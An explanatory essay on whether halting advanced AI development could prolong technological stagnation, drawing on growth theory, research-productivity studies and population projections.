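# Technological stagnation as a catastrophic risk that an AI halt could prolong

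## What stagnation means and how an AI halt could prolong it

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology and output per person grow very slowly or not at all, without a sudden collapse. Some economists and philosophers think the world is drifting into one. They argue that new ideas take more and more researchers to find, and that the supply of researchers will dwindle once populations begin to shrink. Several of them see the main way out as AI that can do most of the work of human researchers, including systems beyond human ability. Some scientists and politicians want governments to stop the development of such AI because they fear it could escape human control or kill everyone. If both groups' worries are justified, stopping AI to avoid one catastrophe could prolong another by delaying the way out of stagnation.

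### Stagnation, recession, collapse and choice

People use "stagnation" to mean different things. The investor Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, has complained since about 2011 that technological progress has slowed. In a June 2025 New York Times interview with Ross Douthat, quoted at length in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), Thiel said that ships, trains and planes kept getting faster until Concorde and the Apollo missions. After that, he thinks, only computing kept up the pace. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the *End Notes* to his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes a more severe slowdown, a century in which world output grows more slowly than its recent 2 to 4 percent a year and tends towards a standstill. He considers the modern era of growth over when the rate drops back below 1 percent.

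For the argument about AI, stagnation has to mean growth close to zero for many decades or centuries, which is a stricter definition than Thiel's. By this definition, rich countries have slowed down since 1970 but have not stagnated.

The Islamic world after its Golden Age is a regional example of stagnation. Historians disagree about when its science slowed and by how much, though MacAskill thinks it clear that a marked slowdown began between 1200 and 1400. Printing illustrates the gap that opened with Europe. The political scientist Ahmet Kuru, whom MacAskill cites, estimates that the Ottomans printed about 50,000 copies of books over the eighteenth century, compared with a billion from European presses. The Ottoman Empire was a great power for much of this period, so the stagnation did not depend on a collapse.

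A recession is much shorter than stagnation, with output falling for months or perhaps a couple of years before growth resumes. The US recession around the 2008 financial crisis lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. A collapse is a rapid loss of population, institutions and know-how, as when the western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century. A society can also lose technology slowly, which blurs the line between collapse and stagnation. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, its people then gradually lost their complex tools, until bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

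In a chosen steady state, people decide that they have enough. John Stuart Mill defended this idea in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He hoped that population and capital would stop growing while people kept improving their minds and even their tools, and took the gains as leisure. Whether a flat growth rate is a misfortune depends largely on whether people chose it. A long AI halt would blur this distinction because the generation that voted for it would also be choosing for later generations.

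### Compound growth and total factor productivity

Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates lead to enormous differences in output over time. If output per person grows at rate g, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times what it was. At 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years and reaches about seven times its starting level in a century. At 0.1 percent, it rises by about a tenth in a century. After three centuries, output per person is about 380 times its starting level at 2 percent growth, but only about 35 percent above it at 0.1 percent.

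The two Koreas illustrate the difference between growth and stagnation. South Korea's output per person rose from $1,317 in 1953 to $37,928 in 2018, in constant dollars, or about 5.3 percent a year. North Korea's was $2,462 in 1943 and $1,596 in 2018, though its statistics are unreliable. South Korea could grow that fast partly because it was adopting technology invented elsewhere. The stagnation argument concerns countries at the technological frontier, which have no more advanced countries to copy.

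In the models that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in 1956, which underlie modern growth theory, growth lasts only if technology keeps improving. Investment alone cannot sustain it, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last.

The usual measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A standard formula is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital (often about a third) and A is total factor productivity. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by taking growth in output and subtracting α times growth in capital and (1 − α) times growth in labour. If output and capital both grow by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and α is one third, total factor productivity has grown by about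 1.3 percent.

This leftover includes gains from sources other than inventions, such as better-organised markets. It also misses some of what inventions contribute, since a new technology often prompts firms to build new capital and the formula credits that growth to the capital. Despite these limitations, the American figures are consistent with the stagnation theorists' view. Growth in total factor productivity has been declining for decades, apart from a short revival in the late 1990s as information technology spread.

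### Temporary, indefinite and permanent halts

An AI halt is an enforced stop to developing more capable AI, though people could keep using the AI they already have. Even supporters have trouble agreeing on the details. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. How the halt ends is the detail that matters most for stagnation.

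A temporary halt has a fixed end, while an indefinite halt does not. The best-known proposal of roughly the first kind is the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", though "at least" allows for a longer pause. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later backed an indefinite prohibition on superintelligence, to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that building it would be safe, which scientists may never reach. A draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes both appeals.

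A permanent halt is one that is never lifted. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had its rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the "first prominent American politician" to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the pause as temporary, but the pause has no end date, so it is indefinite in the sense used here.

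The permanent part covers more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This would very probably include an AI that could do most of a researcher's work, which is the kind of AI needed to escape stagnation.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks a temporary halt could well become indefinite.

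### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case that an AI halt could prolong a catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Without advanced AI, growth in technology and output per person will fade to almost nothing.
2. The fading would last very long, for centuries at least.
3. Stagnation of that length is a catastrophe.
4. Advanced AI, if it does not itself end in disaster, would prevent it.
5. An AI halt would last long enough to matter.

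The conclusion depends on all five. If growth does not fade, a halt would forgo whatever AI might have added, perhaps a great deal, but no stagnation would follow. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) thinks taboo is the main thing holding back human cloning and genetic enhancement, and he expects that some country would try them if stagnation loomed. If growth fades but recovers by itself within a generation or two, the world would have had a long bad period of a kind it has come through before.

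Low growth does not itself kill anyone, so the claim that long stagnation would be a catastrophe needs explaining. Its proponents give different reasons. MacAskill, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* retells it, compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stops, and who is safe only at the top. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), emphasises the cures and longer lives that people would miss. Thiel thinks a stagnant society "unravels". He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than themselves, and says existing institutions all presuppose growth.

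Thiel's reason is the weakest of these, at least as a general rule. Nearly all societies before the eighteenth century lived with growth close to zero, some for many centuries. He allows for something similar himself when he mentions a static feudal society as a possible outcome. But he can fairly say that earlier societies had no pension systems or public debts built on the expectation of growth.

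Advanced AI might also be too weak to end stagnation. Thiel guesses that it will matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, adding perhaps one percentage point to annual growth for ten or fifteen years. That would raise output by about 10 to 16 percent before the boost ended. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and how technology develops, and much less about technical facts. It places a heavy burden of argument on those who call the transformation inevitable.

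The effect of a halt also depends on its length. A six-month halt would delay whatever AI would have brought by about six months. Growth would presumably take decades to fade, so a short halt could end before any stagnation set in. Stagnation attributable to a halt could not last much longer than the halt itself, unless the world had by then lost the researchers or the will to start again.

The argument as a whole can be unlikely even if each of its five premises is plausible. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 17 percent. This calculation is a little too strict because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, if growth fell by only half, that would still be a loss.

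Even certainty about all five would not settle whether to halt. Suppose a halt is permanent and works perfectly, and measure all harms relative to a future in which AI goes well. The halt leads to stagnation, with harm S, while continuing carries a probability p of AI failure, a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, with harm F. Leaving everything else aside, the halt is better whenever pF is greater than S, or p is greater than S/F. If AI failure would be twenty times as bad as stagnation, the halt is justified when the risk exceeds 5 percent. If it would be only twice as bad, the risk has to exceed 50 percent. The argument therefore identifies a possibly large harm from halting but doesn't show whether that harm outweighs the risk of AI failure. Bostrom makes a related point that both paths carry risk when he likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

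### Who holds what

The argument combines claims from people who disagree about what to do. MacAskill makes much of the case that growth will slow and stay slow. He rated stagnation the most likely of four courses for this century, at 35 percent, and assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) would end it: "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating." But he does not conclude that a halt would be a mistake, and he says in his book that he does not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad.

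Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, 170,000 of whom die each day. He concludes that they should often accept a considerable risk to get superintelligence fairly soon, though perhaps with a brief pause near the end. His argument does not depend on growth slowing.

Barnett and Thiel add a point missing from the five premises, that a halt could cause stagnation as well as fail to end it. Barnett thinks a long halt would probably need a world government to enforce it, and that over centuries people under such a regime might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. He does not find this especially plausible, and he remains unsure about brief pauses. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views, describes his warning about an Antichrist who promises peace and safety but delivers a stagnant global state, and presents AI as the only promising technology for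 avoiding that outcome. Thiel was more grudging in a 2025 interview, where he called AI "the only thing we have" and said he was not sure it would be enough.

Lifland, by contrast, puts the chance of stagnation this century at 5 percent and thinks speeding up AI is a bad idea. But his estimate is low largely because he expects advanced AI before 2100, which would not happen under an AI halt, so it is weak evidence about the risk of stagnation under a halt.

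Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They could accept that growth is fading and still want the ban. They regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so for them almost no harm from waiting could outweigh that risk. The treaty they propose has no end date, but as Bostrom reads them, they would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

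## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The belief that growth will fade without advanced AI starts from the observation that the United States devotes many times more effort to research than it did in the 1930s, yet its technology improves no faster. If each improvement takes more work than the last, growth depends on a rising number of researchers, and it will slow when that number rises more slowly. Economists dispute both the observation and how much follows from it.

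### The slowdown since 1970

The economist Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* popularised the idea that the easy gains are gone. As Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises it, Cowen thought the US economy had spent two centuries picking low-hanging fruit, including plentiful land, immigrant workers, wider schooling and the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. He argued that most of these gains had been used up and technology had reached a plateau. He did not expect the plateau to last forever, and wrote in the book's subtitle that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better".

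Robert Gordon, an economic historian, made the case in far more detail in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He called the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century, in which electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life. Many of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses with cars, can happen only once. Gordon estimated that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014. He expected output per person to grow by about 0.8 percent a year until 2040. At that slow rate, it would still double in under 90 years.

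Gordon is more convincing about the past than the future. Indoor plumbing was a one-time gain, but that is little evidence about inventions nobody has made yet. Joel Mokyr, his colleague at Northwestern University, objects that science also gets better tools as it advances, such as computers and gene sequencers, which let researchers find things they couldn't before.

The figures did not improve much in the years after Gordon's data ended. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who developed many of the models in this debate, reviewed the figures for a central bankers' conference. His paper, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), reports that total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003, but only 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. Jones also looked at manufacturing, where output is easier to measure, because many people suspect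 that the statistics miss the value of free services such as internet search. Growth slowed more sharply in manufacturing, from 1.6 percent to 0.4 percent, and productivity there had hardly risen since 2005. Other rich countries slowed too, and an essay in Asterisk dates the start of the slowdown in advanced economies to about fifty years ago.

US output per hour worked has since grown faster, rising by nearly 3 percent in 2024, well above its average growth rate in the 2010s. But output per hour can rise just because firms buy more machines, so it does not measure technology alone. A single year can also mislead, and even the revival of the late 1990s faded after several years.

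The trend in output per person is less worrying than the trend in total factor productivity. In the United States, output per person has stayed close to a trend of 2 percent annual growth for 150 years. To see how such steady growth could still be at risk, we need a model of where ideas come from.

### The idea equation

Ideas differ from most goods in that any number of people can use them at once. Only one patient can have a given hour of a surgeon's time, but every hospital in the world can use the same vaccine design. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Because everyone can share an idea, income per person depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. More people looking for ideas can therefore make everybody richer.

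Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts the search for ideas into one equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is less than 1, some of the extra researchers duplicate work, as when two laboratories race to find the same drug.

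The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a given group of researchers can keep raising technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Each time technology doubles, that percentage halves if β is 1 and falls to an eighth if β is 3.

The steady growth rate follows in a few steps. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, and technology grows at a constant rate g. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant too. That happens only if N^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λn and the second at βg. Setting them equal gives

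g = λn/β

With n = 1 percent, λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows by about 0.33 percent a year and takes about 210 years to double. The number of researchers would have to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent a year with the same λ and β.

In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, lasting growth requires a growing number of researchers. In Romer's original model, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth forever, and a growing number would make growth accelerate. Economists can check whether β is zero.

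A change in how fast the number of researchers grows affects technology growth only gradually. Suppose the number of researchers has been growing by 3 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, and the researchers' growth then drops to 1 percent. Using Jones's formula for the transition, with β at 3, technology growth would take about 29 years to fall halfway to its new rate of 0.33 percent. The speed depends heavily on β. In one of Jones's own examples, where growth falls from 2 percent toward 1 percent, getting halfway takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2.

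### How much research each improvement takes

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether β is zero. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the research effort behind it. Because researchers differ in skill, the paper measures effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, rather than by counting researchers. This gives roughly the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

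"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared growth in total factor productivity with investment in intellectual property across the US economy. Research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had, if anything, slowed. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, or more than 5 percent a year, halving every 13 or 14 years. Jones puts β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, at about 3 for the economy if λ is 1. That value of λ means that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress at a given level of technology.

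The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace, equal to 35 percent growth a year, from the early 1970s into the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

Chips have the lowest β of all the cases. Research effort on them grew by about 7 percent a year while their density grew by 35 percent, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. Chips became hundreds of thousands of times denser over the period, so the 18-fold increase in difficulty was small by comparison. The whole economy needed a similar increase in research for a much smaller improvement in technology.

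In farming, Bloom and colleagues compared yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with research on improving those crops. Research multiplied while yields kept rising at roughly the same pace, and β was around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. In medicine, they estimated the years of life gained from fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease, and compared them with the number of clinical trials and scientific publications. Research productivity fell here too, but for cancer it rose until about the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

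The separate cases have a weakness, because any single line of technology will probably run into diminishing returns eventually, and people respond by opening new lines. Someone who studied only candles would conclude that lighting had reached its limit. Growth theorists have proposed models in which research gets no harder within each product line and the growing number of researchers spreads out over a growing number of lines. The falling research productivity within lines counts against those models, but only economy-wide figures can show whether new lines make up for the exhaustion of old ones. In the United States, new lines apparently have not done so. Economists have since applied the method elsewhere. Nintil's review of the debate mentions a study by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund, who found declines in research productivity among firms in China and Germany.

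### Are they measuring ideas?

One dispute is whether to measure progress in percentages or in absolute amounts. An OECD publication illustrates it with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort in US agriculture stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. The yearly gain therefore fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, so by the method of Bloom and colleagues, ideas got harder to find. One might object that roughly the same research effort added the same amount of corn each year.

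Alexey Guzey and co-authors made this objection in a 2021 critique, arguing that the finding depends on the choice of measure and that many of the series, including US total factor productivity, do not look exponential. If progress normally comes in constant steps, the percentage growth rate falls simply because each step is added to a larger total.

The critics' point is fair but changes less than it seems to, because the idea equation also produces constant steps from a constant number of researchers when β is 1. Even in the pattern the critics prefer, percentage growth fades unless research effort rises. They can fairly say, though, that fading percentages need not feel like stagnation. A country that adds 2 percent of today's income each year would be three times as rich after one century and seven times as rich after three centuries, even though its growth rate would by then have fallen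 below 0.3 percent.

Guzey and co-authors also think nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. Italy and Spain are good evidence for this view. Total factor productivity fell in both countries for two decades, though Jones notes that their stock of ideas clearly did not shrink. He blames worsening misallocation, with more workers and capital ending up in the wrong firms. If something similar has held back American productivity, the economy-wide estimate of β is too high. Chip density and crop yields do not have this problem because they are physical quantities, and the evidence from them still points to β above zero.

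The measure of effort also has problems. The investment series for the whole economy includes software and entertainment, even songs and films, which few people would call research, but Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used the number of full-time researchers instead. Jones suspects that official figures leave out a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new company. This matters mainly if the missing share has changed. If firms in the 1930s did more of their inventing informally on the shop floor and later moved it into research departments, effort has grown less than the figures suggest.

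Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise a different objection. Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, although research can take many years to affect growth. New knowledge adds to a stock that raises productivity for a long time but also loses its usefulness. In crop research, for example, pests adapt and breeders have to replace varieties that once resisted them.

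The delay between research and its results probably cannot explain the decline in research productivity on its own. If research grows at a steady rate and always takes ten years to produce results, comparing this year's progress with this year's researchers understates productivity by the same proportion every year, which leaves the trend unchanged. A delay distorts the trend only when the growth of research speeds up or slows down. The loss of existing knowledge matters more, because if some research only replaces what was lost, technology may advance more slowly even though researchers are as inventive as ever. This is hardly reassuring about stagnation, since a larger stock of knowledge then needs more researchers just to maintain it.

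### Patents and growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It separates two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and builds a 46-year record of patenting that covers all US firms. Patents per researcher rose over time, and there was little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

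In a revised version of their paper, Fort and colleagues (2026) report that patents per unit of research input have risen and that extra research still yields at least as many extra patents as it used to. Labour productivity grows faster at firms that patent more, and this link has held fairly steady, but the growth that patents do not account for has fallen. These findings suggest that the part of the economy that produces ideas is working reasonably well and that the slowdown in growth has other causes.

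How much this counts against Bloom and colleagues depends on whether a patent today represents as much of an idea as one in 1980, which there is reason to doubt. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found in 2001 that American chip makers began patenting far more aggressively after courts strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, largely to have something to bargain with when rivals sued them. The rise in patents per researcher might therefore partly reflect legal strategy. The result for high-quality patents reduces this worry but does not remove it. Many useful inventions are also never patented, and they could account for some of the growth that patents don't explain.

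Still, the finding allows for explanations other than a shortage of ideas. The *Asterisk* essay suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. A better product does little for national productivity if its maker cannot take customers and workers from established firms. If that is the main problem, governments could address it through competition policy or regulation, and stagnation would be easier to avoid than the idea equation implies.

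The answer also affects what more researchers could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is simply to add researchers, human or artificial. If the bottleneck is elsewhere, adding many researchers would accomplish less, though probably still something, because more patents are still associated with more growth in Fort and colleagues' data.

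### The dispute over disruptive science

People often cite a 2023 *Nature* study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk as further evidence that discovery is slowing. Park, Leahey and Funk examined about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and used how later authors cited each one to judge whether it replaced earlier work or built on it.

A paper scores close to +1 if later papers cite it without also citing the older works in its reference list, because it has presumably made those works less relevant. It scores close to −1 if later papers cite the older works alongside it, because it has consolidated existing knowledge. Park and co-authors calculated the scores five years after publication and found that the average for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same,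 so the fall in the average came with a huge increase in more ordinary work.

In 2024, Vincent Holst and co-authors argued that the decline was an artefact of the data. Many entries in the databases have no recorded references. If such an entry is cited, it automatically gets the maximum score of +1, because no later paper can be recorded as also citing its references. These entries are more common among older papers, which raises the early averages. Holst and co-authors also found that a plotting error had hidden them from the charts of the score distribution. In their reanalysis, the shrinking share of entries without references accounted for the reported decline.

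Park and co-authors replied that the decline persists when they exclude those entries or adjust for them statistically. The size of the decline is therefore very uncertain, and the original figure deserves little weight. Citation habits have also changed a great deal since 1945, as reference lists have grown longer and searching has become easier. The measure is also only indirectly related to economic growth, since a world in which scientists steadily improved on existing work could still get richer quickly. The evidence from productivity is stronger, despite its problems.

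### How growth kept going

Rising costs per improvement do not mean that growth will stop. Chip makers faced rising costs for forty years and still doubled density every two years because they kept hiring researchers. In the idea equation, growth can stay constant forever at any value of β if the number of researchers grows fast enough. The greater concern is where the extra researchers came from and whether more can be found.

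US output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones has estimated how much of that growth came from different sources. Better schooling contributed about 0.5 percentage points. Americans averaged about 4 years of education in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and each additional year makes a worker about 5 to 7 percent more productive. Another 0.2 points came from a rise in the share of people with jobs, mainly because women entered the workforce.

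The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Jones attributes about 0.3 of them to a better match between people and jobs as discrimination declined. White men's share of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers, for example, fell from 94 percent in 1960 to 60 percent in 2010. Around 0.7 points came from a rising share of people and money going into research. US investment in intellectual property, for example, rose from about 1 percent of output in the 1930s to more than 6 percent. Only the last 0.3 points came from population growth.

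Nearly all of these gains can happen only once. Schooling cannot go up by a year every decade forever, and in recent generations it has nearly levelled off. The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent. If all the one-off gains stopped and the population kept growing as before, growth would be about 0.3 percent a year, according to what Jones calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The idea equation gives the same rate because he built the same assumptions into both. He fixes the ratio λ/β at one third and assumes that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, and the split between research share and population follows from that. With a ratio of one half, population would account for 0.5 percentage points of growth.

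An earlier calculation gives some support to the lower figure. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Jones compared 1.61 percent annual growth in the stock of ideas with 4.2 percent growth in research effort, which implies a ratio of 0.38. If research effort grew by only 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas would eventually grow by just under 0.4 percent a year.

Some of the slowdown may already reflect a shortage of new researchers. According to figures Jones collected, growth in research employment after 2002 fell from 3.2 to 2.1 percent a year in the United States, from 3.7 to 3.1 percent in fifteen EU countries, and from 3.3 to 0.5 percent in Japan. If β is 3, research growing one percentage point more slowly would eventually slow technological growth by about a third of a point. US productivity growth fell by half a point over roughly the same time, so slower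 growth in research could explain a large part of the decline.

Yet one-off gains can last a long time. Researchers make up only about 1 percent of American workers. If their share kept rising by 2 percent a year, the rate Jones infers for the past, it would take about 115 years to reach 10 percent. Later recruits might be less talented than earlier ones, but much of the world's talent has so far gone unused. Women were only 12 percent of US inventors in 2020, up from 4 percent in 1976. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few of their people could work at the frontier of technology. Jones expects these reserves to support growth for some decades. Rising research costs alone therefore don't seem to be enough reason to conclude that stagnation is near.

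The outlook is worse if the number of researchers eventually levels off, because growth then slows at a pace that depends on β. The results below come from solving the idea equation for a constant number of researchers, with technology initially growing by 1 percent a year.

| β | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Technology after 300 years | Growth rate after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
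| 0 | 2.7 | 20 | 1% |
| 0.2, as for computer chips | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.63% |
| 1, constant absolute gains | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.25% |
| 3, as for the US economy | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.10% |

Technology keeps improving in every row, without any upper limit, as *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) notes for a constant population. But with β at 3, three centuries of research would produce slightly less progress than 80 years of steady growth at 1 percent. That is stagnation in all but the strictest sense, and it assumes that the number of researchers doesn't fall.

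## How a shrinking population could end growth

If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving, though more and more slowly, but if the number keeps falling, technology approaches a ceiling and growth ends. Jones calculates this ceiling in "The End of Economic Growth?" Growth models usually assume a constant or growing population, yet women in nearly all rich countries now have fewer than two children on average.

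### The ceiling on technology

Jones starts from the idea equation, in which technology A grows at the rate α × N^λ × A^(−β), where N is the number of researchers. For simplicity he treats everyone as a part-time researcher, so N is also the population. He then assumes that N shrinks at a constant rate η, so a population of N0 today falls to N0 × e^(−ηt) after t years.

The next step is to multiply both sides of the equation by A^β. The left side then equals the yearly change in A^β divided by β. The right side becomes α × N0^λ × e^(−ληt), which depends only on time. Adding up the changes from today to year t gives

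(A/A0)^β = 1 + (βg0/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

where A0 is today's technology and g0 is its growth rate today. As the years pass, e^(−ληt) shrinks to zero and technology approaches its ceiling, A*:

A*/A0 = (1 + βg0/(λη))^(1/β)

Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year today, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. The ceiling is then the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level, so technology never quite doubles. It covers half the distance to the ceiling in about 43 years, and growth drops below 0.1 percent a year after about 130 years. If both initial growth and the population decline are half as fast, the ceiling is the same but the halfway point comes after about 85 years.

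Technology has a ceiling even if ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). The ceiling is then e^(g0/η), or about 7.4 times today's level in the same example.

The ceiling exists because a population shrinking by 1 percent a year will do only as much research over its entire future as today's researchers would do in 100 years. If it shrinks by half a percent a year, the figure is 200 years.

The table shows the ceiling on technology, as a multiple of today's level, for different rates of population decline. The ceilings are based on a λ of 1 and current technology growth of 2 percent a year. The fertility figures are approximate and based on a generation length of 30 years.

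| Population decline per year | Births per woman | Ceiling if β = 0 | Ceiling if β = 1 | Ceiling if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 55 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If β is 3, the speed of the population decline makes little difference. Even a constant population would raise technology to only about 2.7 times today's level in 300 years. Most of the slowdown would therefore come from the number of researchers no longer growing, and the population decline would then end the very slow growth that remained.

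An initial growth rate of 2 percent is also optimistic, since part of the past growth in American incomes came from one-off gains. Jones uses 1 percent and finds that income would level off 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on λ and β. If growth starts at 0.6 percent, the recent rate for American total factor productivity, technology would level off only about 40 percent above today's level. Jones also assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they lost it at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall.

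### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. In his alternative, the "Expanding Cosmos", population, knowledge and income per person all grow forever. The outcome depends on whether families average slightly more or slightly fewer than two children, a difference parents have no particular reason to care about.

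Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents in this version of the model value having descendants but ignore the chance that their children will discover something useful to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. He sets the numbers so that the population shrinks by half a percent a year if nobody intervenes. The best policy, which takes account of the children's ideas, would make the population grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent.

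But a society that adopts the best policy too late still ends up on the Empty Planet. As knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, an extra person's ideas add less and less to what everyone already knows. The benefit of a larger population eventually becomes too small to justify the time it takes to raise more children. In Jones's example, this happens once technology grows by less than about 0.1 percent a year. After that, the population eventually shrinks even under the best policy, and once it starts to shrink, income per person rises by only another 31 percent.

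In Jones's model, if technology grows by 1 percent a year today, the point of no return is about 240 years away. People would still be physically able to have more children after that, but they would stay in the trap because, by the model's standard of welfare, the benefits of more children would no longer outweigh the drawbacks. A society that wanted a larger population for other reasons could still leave the trap.

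The Expanding Cosmos also has drawbacks. People would spend 46 percent of their time raising children, up from an eighth. At 1.16 percent a year, the population would multiply by a thousand in about 600 years, to roughly 8 trillion. Earth could hardly support that many people, so growth that depends on ever more human researchers must eventually end, even if governments choose the best policies.

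### How far the population could fall

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition in the summer of 2026, gives an 80 percent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the central projection is that the population will reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries they have fewer than 2.1. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below this replacement level, because the large generations already born are still having children.

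World population could peak much sooner. In the United Nations' low-fertility scenario, it starts to decline around the early 2060s, according to *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026). The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (*Terra Incognita*, 2026) think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They found that most of the fall in fertility has happened outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. They expect population to peak in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

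Long-run growth depends less on when the population peaks than on what happens afterwards. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) follows an earlier United Nations projection to 2100, then assumes that fertility in every country moves gradually towards the same rate. If that rate is 1.2 births per woman, as in East Asia, the world population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. At 1.5, as in Europe, it falls below 1 billion 60 years later and below 500 million 90 years later than in the first case. At 1.66, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

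These projections assume that life expectancy rises to 100. Raising it to 120 makes little difference, since people would live longer without having more children.

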